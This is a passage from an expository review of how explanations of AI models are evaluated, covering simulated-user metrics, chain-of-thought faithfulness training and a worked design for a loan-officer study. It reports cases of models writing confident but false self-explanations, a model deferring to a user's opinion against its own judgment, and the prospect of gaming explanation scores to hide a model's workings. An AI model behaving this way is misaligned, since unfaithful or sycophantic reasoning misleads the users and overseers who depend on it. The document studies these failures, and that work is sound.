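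The two groups count equally because leaking explanations would otherwise dominate the score. Hase and colleagues used T5 to estimate that even human-written explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on common-sense questions and 97 per cent on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leaking a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious, but they wanted to know whether the explanation also contained useful information.

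The adjustment can give a few cases too much influence. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3 per cent. It also counts lucky guesses as leaks. With three possible answers, a simulated user that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess correctly about a third of the time.

LAS would probably not have detected the explanation that merely named the classes. It checks whether an explanation reveals the output for the case it accompanies, but in *ConSim* the test texts have no explanations. If the simulated user were given the explanations from the learning phase but not the test text, it could not tell a dentist's biography from a surgeon's. It would have to guess, so LAS would classify most of the explanations as non-leaking. The explanation leaked the meaning of the labels, which helps only when the simulated user can see the text it has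 to classify.

A more direct check is to compare each method with the explanation that only names the classes. A method that does no better may only have revealed the labels. When the names were hidden, none of the real methods did better than that explanation.

### Confident explanations that are wrong

In Poché and colleagues' study, the simulated users mostly kept to their prior beliefs. A simulated user can also make mistakes by relying on an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of unexpected behaviour by language models.

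They began by collecting 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for strange behaviour in the responses and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code could return anything from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently treated the inputs as the limits of the range because of their original names.

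These experiments provide test questions with known answers. A simulated user reads the original conversation and judges whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects between those two thresholds.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. The training examples were reports of earlier investigations. Each report listed the causes the experiments supported, the edits that demonstrated them, along with the measured rates, and the ideas the experiments ruled out.

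Five simulated users, from Gemma 3 12B to the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, answered the test questions with and without the models' explanations. Before training, the explanations did not change the simulated users' accuracy. After training, the explanations made the weakest simulated users more accurate and the strongest less accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training reports described real experiments, with results such as "about 87% of the time". The trained model learned to write the same kind of report without running any experiments. A strong simulated user could already predict well from the conversation, so following a false claim could lower its score more than a weak user's. A weak user did poorly without help, so even a rough guide to which edits tend to matter could improve its score.

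A separate test shows how unreliable the trained explanations could be. After a user gave an opinion on whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, the models gave their own verdict, and the researchers asked them to explain it. The table shows how often the models cited the user's opinion as a reason, both when removing that opinion would have changed the verdict and when it would not.

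| Who explained the verdict | Opinion changed the verdict | Opinion made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen 8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen 397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining either model's verdict | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to the user's opinion, but not to distinguish the cases where the opinion had mattered. The larger model learned to distinguish them to some extent. Judging by the first column alone, both models would seem to have become much more honest.

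Training may still have improved the explanations in some ways. When the researchers selected behaviours with a single clear cause, such as one phrase in the prompt, all the trained models named that cause more often than before training. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the same automated process produced both the training reports and the answers to this test. If the result holds, an explanation can become more accurate about the main cause and still mislead a reader with false details.

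The effect of a simulated user's strength varies across studies. Here explanations helped the weakest simulated users, whereas in Poché and colleagues' study they harmed the weakest. The two studies also used very different explanations. One used example texts with concepts or short justifications, and the other used detailed reports about a particular mistake. In Mayne and colleagues' study of records such as those of patients and employees, explanations helped strong simulated users too, but less than weak ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explanations are easier to get right for decisions about such records than for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

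They also tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or lists of features. On average, none of the tools made the simulated user more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. The tools changed its answers, sometimes by revealing a relevant association and sometimes by misleading the user, but the helpful and harmful changes offset one another. An average gain of zero therefore isn't evidence that a simulated user ignored what it read.

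### Training a model to raise the score

Once researchers can compute a score automatically, they can train a model to increase it. In an early example from 2020, Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped a simulated user, and penalised explanations that leaked the answer. This training raised the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score in some settings.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. In their main experiments, they added a cue to a two-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The training then went as follows:

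1. The task model answers the question with the cue, writing out its reasoning, and separately answers it without the cue.
2. A simulated user reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites the reasoning, for example to admit that the cue mattered, until the simulated user predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
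4. Training makes the task model more likely to produce the successful reasoning and less likely to produce the unsuccessful reasoning.

A second simulated user attempts the same prediction without seeing the reasoning. Training gives extra weight to cases where seeing the reasoning changes whether the prediction is correct.

The training rewards reasoning that lets a reader tell whether the cue affected the answer, but it does not discourage the model from following cues. After training, one model was asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving. The model reasoned that this was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes. But the user had said no, so the model wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

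Because cues changed only a minority of answers, Hase and Potts did not use plain accuracy. They measured how well the simulated user detected a cue's influence with

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

A simulated user that correctly identifies 64 per cent of the answers influenced by the cue and 81 per cent of those that were not has a G-mean of √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. A simulated user that always predicts no influence scores zero, however rare influence is.

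With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the task model, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four data sets. The simulated user that didn't see the reasoning barely improved, so the gain came from the reasoning.

The reasoning in the donut case also includes the answer the model would have given without the cue, which is what the simulated user has to predict. A check like the one in LAS would probably count this as leaking. But a reader would want to know the leaked answer, because it shows that the user's opinion changed the verdict. This supports Hase and colleagues' view that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad.

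### When the score improves for other reasons

Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied follow-up questions written by a language model. To keep the simulated user from just answering the questions itself, they kept only questions on which it and the task model disagreed about the right answer. Training improved the simulated user's accuracy by about two points, much less than it did with cues.

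On two of the four data sets, the simulated user that saw only the task model's original answer improved as well, so even this gain came from the task model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points.

Training on cues could also change the task model's answers. Reasoning can correct a simulated user only when that user would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. Giving these cases extra weight therefore teaches the model both to follow cues and to produce reasoning that reveals this. Hase and Potts found that too much weight could make the model follow cues more often, and chose a weight that kept the rate roughly constant for large models. Without that precaution, a model might become easier to explain because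 it follows cues more often.

The training method affected the length of the model's reasoning, but longer reasoning was evidently not necessary for a higher score. When Hase and Potts rewarded the model for its own successful attempts and left out the rewriting, its reasoning grew from an average of 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the average stayed about the same, at 133 words, and the model did better on cues it had not seen in training, with a G-mean of about 81 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without rewriting.

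### How far the gains carry over

The gains from cue training carried over to new cues and new subjects. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other data sets, including medical exam questions.

The gains did not extend to every kind of cue. Training on cues that favoured an answer raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 per cent, but training on cues that argued against an answer, for example by marking it as incorrect, raised it only from 53 to 57 per cent. There was also no sign that training on cues helped with the more varied follow-up questions, or that training on those questions helped with cues. Hase and Potts report a 35-point gain for cues and a two-point gain for varied questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this contrast as a warning that tests with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general.

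In another experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the follow-up question, so the model had to explain how it would respond to a cue it hadn't yet seen. It learned to guess which cue might appear, and its reasoning was no help when it guessed wrong.

There is less evidence on whether the gains carry over to other simulated users. Hase and Potts ran the training with models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families as simulated users. The choice of model made little difference when rewriting was used, but without rewriting most models gave weak results, and the best was a DeepSeek model that reasoned before it predicted.

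These comparisons show that the method works with more than one simulated user. A stricter test would train a model with one simulated user and score it with another, since reasoning that helps one may not help the other. This risk seems small for cues, because almost any reader will understand a plain admission that the model deferred to a professor. It is greater for the varied follow-up questions, which the researchers selected because they surprised a particular simulated user. Language models' scores can't show whether people would predict the trained models better.

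### Accidents and deliberate manipulation

Most of the evidence concerns accidents. Nobody designed the real concept explanations to reveal the hidden labels, and Karvonen and colleagues were trying to make explanations more accurate but produced some that misled strong simulated users. There is good evidence that such accidents happen, because the researchers could compare every prediction with the task model's actual output. It is much less certain how common they are, because the results on shortcuts and hidden labels come from one study of familiar classification tasks, and the finding that explanations hurt strong simulated users comes from two task models.

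Neither Poché and colleagues nor Hase and Potts tested deliberate manipulation, in which a model or developer with something to conceal seeks a high score while hiding how the model works. Poché and colleagues came close when they built the explanation that only named the classes. It proves that an empty explanation can score well, but they made it to expose a flaw in the test, not to hide anything. Hase and Potts show that training can raise a score a great deal, but they rewarded models for revealing what influenced them. There is more direct evidence about people, such as the experts who trusted a biased bail model after reading a summary that left out race.

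A developer could also mislead others by choosing a favourable test, even without writing any false explanations. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, the same empty explanation added 13.8 points when the class names were hidden and almost nothing when they were visible. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the same explanations appeared to help or to harm depending on which simulated user was chosen.

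## Testing a transparency claim in practice

The claim that an explanation makes a model easier to understand is a claim about people, so the evidence for it has to come from people. Most published research on explanations includes no such evidence, although estimates of the proportion vary widely.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts with words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Excluding reviews and papers not in English left 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. Sixteen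 were off topic, 109 had no evaluation with people, and 128 had one. The figure in the title is 128 out of 18,254, or 0.7 per cent.

The true share is probably higher. The second search did not include the phrases "user study" or "participants", so it could easily miss an abstract that described a study in those words. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, though the two searches may not cover the same papers. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users.

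Medicine seems to do better. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, a trade-press report on a review of 371 publications, 104 relied mainly on experts or users to validate their explanations and 178 did not validate them at all. But many of the experts only checked whether an explanation looked plausible, and a misleading explanation can look plausible too.

Suh and colleagues also report a more reliable result, which does not depend on the size of the whole field. Of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases about human evaluation, 46 per cent had not evaluated their explanations with people. Some claimed that a method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared a method's output with labels that people had written earlier.

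The tests researchers do run are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, while others compared it with one that contained grammatical errors. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies had no baseline or placebo explanations and poorly represented real users and settings.

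### What Anthropic reports about its models' reasoning

Developers of language models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its earlier tests checked whether a model's reasoning admitted to subtle misbehaviour, but recent models rarely misbehaved in those ways, so the tests no longer gave meaningful results. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and quote Anthropic's statement as a reason for using normalized simulatability gain, which doesn't depend on catching the model in a mistake.

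Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. Its staff had reviewed many examples from late in training, and a smaller number from automated audits, without finding reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. Such a review can catch reasoning that contradicts the model's behaviour, but it is much less likely to catch reasoning that leaves out something important, such as a user's opinion that changed the answer, because the transcript may still look consistent. Someone has to remove the opinion and run the model again to find the omission.

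Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the reasoning shown to users as having an "uncertain degree of accuracy". The company's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model gave a confident answer despite being unsure. This matters to anyone who uses an answer's tone to decide whether to check it. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 5 about its circumstances, the model often noted that it could not introspect reliably.

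These documents mostly address whether people who monitor a model can learn something from its reasoning. They don't show whether a particular group of users makes better decisions after reading an explanation, and testing that requires a separate study.

### Turning a claim into a plan

Suppose a bank uses a model that recommends approving or refusing loans, and the model's supplier claims that "this explanation helps loan officers catch the model's errors". The bank can test this by giving officers past applications with the model's recommendations and asking them to accept or reject each recommendation.

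The claim names the users, so the participants should be loan officers who handle this kind of application. Students or online workers would be cheaper, but an explanation can affect people differently depending on what they already know. In the study of exam problems by Palod and colleagues, on problems participants had said they could not solve, they judged 46.7 per cent of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 56.7 per cent when they also saw arguments for and against it. On problems they had said they could solve, they judged 80.0 per cent correctly with the answer alone and 61.5 per cent with the arguments. Each group contained few judgements, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that a benefit for beginners extends to experts.

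The bank's officers should be able to use their knowledge of lending in the test, because they will use it at work. So the bank should not follow Palod and colleagues in looking for people who can't check the answers themselves.

The bank also has to decide which recommendations were wrong. Repayment records are an imperfect guide, because a sound borrower can lose her job and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A panel of senior officers could judge each application from the full file, without seeing the model's recommendation or explanation. Keeping only the cases on which the officers agree makes the correct answers clearer, but it excludes borderline cases and does not remove any prejudice the whole panel shares.

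Each officer judges eight applications: two that the model rightly approved, two that it wrongly approved, two that it rightly refused and two that it wrongly refused. Right and wrong recommendations each include as many approvals as refusals. If all the wrong recommendations were approvals and all the right ones were refusals, a cautious officer who refused everybody would get a perfect score without noticing anything about the model.

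The applications should come from a large pool. If everyone judged the same eight, the result might depend on one unusual case, and recruiting more officers would not help. The bank also shouldn't remove explanations that look bad, since officers would see those in practice too.

### Four displays of the same recommendations

The bank assigns officers at random to four groups. All the groups judge applications from the same pool, with the same recommendations, and only the text below the recommendation differs:

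| Group | Text for an application that the model refused |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Empty explanation | "This recommendation reflects a careful assessment of all the information in the application." |
| Explanation | "Two missed payments in the past year outweighed the applicant's steady income." |
| Rewritten explanation | The same facts with the same emphasis, in a longer and more formal text with bullet points |

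Comparing results with and without the explanation tests the supplier's claim. The placebic control is an empty explanation that should match the real one in length and layout.

The rewritten version tests whether the result depends on presentation. If officers accept more wrong recommendations when the same facts are written more formally, the increase comes from the style. Someone who does not know the study's purpose should check that the rewriting has not added or removed facts, because otherwise the two versions would also differ in content.

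Before collecting data, the bank preregisters the main comparison, the number of officers, the rules for excluding anyone, and the result that would support the claim. A reasonable rule is that the explanation must both raise discrimination and lead officers to accept fewer wrong recommendations. A claim about catching errors needs the second condition because discrimination can rise without people catching more errors, as it did with Palod and colleagues' reasoning traces.

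The plan can also include the order of the other comparisons. The bank could test the explanation against the empty text only if it first beats no explanation, and against the rewritten version only if it also beats the empty text. With this fixed order, the bank does not need a stricter significance threshold for each of the three comparisons.

### Persuasion, information and caution

Suppose officers without an explanation accept 60 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones. An explanation could change their behaviour in several ways:

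| Result | Accept right | Accept wrong | Discrimination (points) | Errors caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Persuasion | 75% | 65% | 10 | 35 |
| Information | 75% | 40% | 35 | 60 |
| Caution | 45% | 35% | 10 | 65 |

In the second row, the explanation makes officers accept 15 more of every 100 recommendations, whether right or wrong. They are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they catch 15 fewer of every 100 errors. Measuring only how often officers accept right recommendations would not distinguish this result from the third row, where they also reject more of the wrong ones.

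Officers catch the most errors in the last row, but only because they trust the model less in general. A notice saying "this model is often wrong" might have the same effect. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which attempts to improve people's use of language models' advice similarly reduced over-reliance but did not make reliance more appropriate. The bank should therefore also set a limit in advance on how many correct recommendations officers may reject in exchange for catching more errors.

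### How many officers the test needs

A small test could miss a useful explanation, so researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power. Suppose the bank would consider a gain of 10 points in discrimination worthwhile. A test with 80 per cent power to detect that gain would have an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result if the explanation really achieved it.

Suppose each group makes n judgements, half on right recommendations and half on wrong ones. Each acceptance rate is then based on n/2 judgements, so when it is near 50 per cent, its variance is about 0.25/(n/2), or 0.5/n. Discrimination is the difference between a group's two acceptance rates, so its variance is 1/n. The gain is the difference between the two groups' discrimination, so its variance is 2/n.

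For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power):

0.10 = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

At eight judgements each, that is about 196 officers per group. The number is large partly because a 10-point gain in discrimination is a small change in behaviour. When half of the recommendations are wrong, a gain of that size means, for example, that officers judge 60 recommendations out of 100 correctly instead of 55.

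The required number falls quickly for larger effects:

| Gain in discrimination | Judgements per group | People per group, eight judgements each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6,280 | 785 |
| 10 points | 1,570 | 196 |
| 15 points | 698 | 87 |
| 25 points | 251 | 31 |

The informative explanation in the earlier example raised discrimination by 25 points, so a small study would probably detect it.

These figures assume that all judgements are independent. In practice, some officers are better than others, so one officer's eight answers carry less information than answers from eight different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

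1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the correctness of one person's judgements. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, and the bank needs 265 officers per group instead of 196. If ρ is 0.1, it needs 334. The correlation has to concern whether judgements are correct, not whether officers accept. An officer who accepts almost everything accepts more right and more wrong recommendations, and much of this cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

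Asking each officer for more judgements helps up to a point. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the bank would need about 153 officers per group, but each would spend two and a half times as long on the task and might get tired.

The bank can also roughly halve the number of officers needed for the main comparison by having each one judge some applications with explanations and some without, in random order. But officers who start with explanations may learn how the model works and use that knowledge when they later judge applications without them, which would make the explanations look less useful. The bank can check for this by comparing the results from the two orders.

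### What reliance costs the bank

Schemmer and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They criticised the "weight of advice" measure because it shows how far people move towards advice, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

If officers make their own decision before they see the recommendation, the bank can calculate two more specific rates: how often officers switch when they were wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their decision when they were right and the model was wrong.

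These rates measure separately how often officers learn from the model and how often they resist it, but they leave out cases where the officer and the model began with the same wrong decision. An explanation might be especially valuable in those cases, because it could reveal a bad reason for a recommendation the officer would otherwise have accepted. Asking officers to decide before they see the advice may also change how they use it, so the bank should do this in the test only if officers will do it at work.

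Neither these rates nor discrimination take account of the cost of different mistakes. A decision-theoretic measure does this by calculating the expected cost of the officers' decisions. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, r the share of right recommendations that officers accept, and w the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. The expected cost per application is

(1 − q) × w × cost of accepting a wrong recommendation + q × (1 − r) × cost of rejecting a right one

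Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time and accepting a wrong recommendation costs the bank $10,000 on average. The table gives the total for 100 applications if rejecting a right recommendation costs $1,000 or $2,000:

| Behaviour | Total cost at $1,000 | Total cost at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | $86,000 | $122,000 |
| Persuasion | $87,500 | $110,000 |
| Information | $62,500 | $85,000 |
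| Caution | $84,500 | $134,000 |
| Accept every recommendation | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reject every recommendation | $90,000 | $180,000 |

In the first row, officers accept five of the ten wrong recommendations, which costs $50,000. They also reject 36 of the 90 right ones, which costs another $36,000 or $72,000, depending on whether each rejection costs $1,000 or $2,000.

The informative explanation costs the least in both columns. The persuasive one makes little difference in the first but saves $12,000 in the second, because officers without an explanation were rejecting too many correct recommendations. Persuasion can therefore save money when a model is usually right. Such a saving would not support the supplier's claim, because officers would be catching fewer errors, and in the second column the bank would save even more by accepting every recommendation.

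The calculation uses acceptance rates from a test in which half of the recommendations were wrong. Officers might become less watchful when only one in ten is wrong, so the bank should treat the totals as rough estimates until it has data from ordinary work. The totals also include only the bank's own costs. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home or a business, and the bank would have to add that loss to the calculation.

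### Where simulated users fit

The supplier may have six versions of the explanation, and the bank may be able to test only one or two on officers. Simulated users can help the bank choose which ones. They should do the officers' task, accepting or rejecting recommendations, and the bank should include the no-explanation and empty-explanation conditions.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulated users, reporting their results separately and preferring more capable language models. They also recommend including many of the task model's errors and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. Lending may not meet the last condition, since language models' training data includes a great deal about who should get a loan. The number of runs also matters. In their replication, Poché and colleagues sampled each setting 50 times and pooled the samples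 in groups of five, so each score was based on 100 predictions instead of 20.

The simulated users should come from different developers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic system card, points out that most of the automated evaluators came from the same family as the model they assessed, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Using different families reduces this risk but does not remove it.

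The bank could then try the two best versions on a few dozen officers, along with one that the simulated users ranked low. Without the low-ranked version, the bank couldn't find out whether the simulated users had rejected something useful to people. A pilot this small can reveal confusing instructions or a very large difference between versions, but it can't reliably show which version is better when the difference is small.

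After the main test, the bank can give simulated users the same applications and see whether each display changes their acceptance rates in the same direction and by a similar amount as it changed the officers'. If so, the bank has some reason to use simulated users to screen the next version of the explanation, but it would still need officers to test the claim itself.

### Cost and artificial tasks

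The cost of studies with people, a common objection to them, depends on who takes part. Palod and colleagues paid participants $3 plus a bonus of up to $2 for a session of about 20 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 196 people would cost less than $2,000, before any recruitment fees. If the bank paid loan officers $40 each, the main comparison, with two groups of 265, would cost $21,200, about as much as two wrong recommendations in the example above. All four groups would cost $42,400.

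Recruiting 530 loan officers may be harder than paying them. Several banks could share a study, or one bank could run a smaller study that would detect only larger effects. If 40 officers each judged 20 applications with explanations and 20 without, the bank would have 800 judgements per condition, and the smallest gain it could detect would be about 14 points at best. If it found no significant difference, the bank could not conclude that the explanation was useless, but it would also have no grounds for repeating the supplier's claim.

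Suh and colleagues also respond to the objection that people are biased and representative samples are hard to find. They argue that the data sets used to measure accuracy have the same problems, and researchers use those anyway. They compare untested explanations with a drug sold without clinical trials. This comparison fits products that affect loans or medical care better than it fits every new method in a research paper. Researchers can reasonably publish a method before testing it on people, as long as they don't claim that it helps people. Suh and colleagues accept that explanations used for scientific discovery may not need broad user tests, because experts can check the discovery directly.

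The objection that test tasks are artificial is harder to answer. Officers in a study know that nobody will lose money, they see far more errors than usual, and they may concentrate better for half an hour than on a busy afternoon. It helps to use real applications and the bank's normal software, and to ask officers for the real decision instead of a stand-in such as predicting the model's output. Paying them for correct judgements gives them some reason to take care.

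A trial during ordinary work would be more realistic but much slower. In the planned test, 265 officers per group each judge four wrong recommendations, which gives 1,060 such judgements per group. If the model is wrong one time in ten, each group would have to process about 10,600 new applications to make that many judgements, and the bank might not learn for years which recommendations were wrong. The bank could instead mix past applications with known answers into the officers' normal queue, but it would have to tell officers that this might happen and make sure that no test decision reached a real applicant.

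Even a good result applies only to the model the bank tested. An update may remove the errors that officers had learned to spot and introduce new ones, just as changes in Anthropic's models made its older faithfulness tests uninformative. The bank should therefore set aside new applications and use them to repeat the comparison when the model or the explanation changes substantially.
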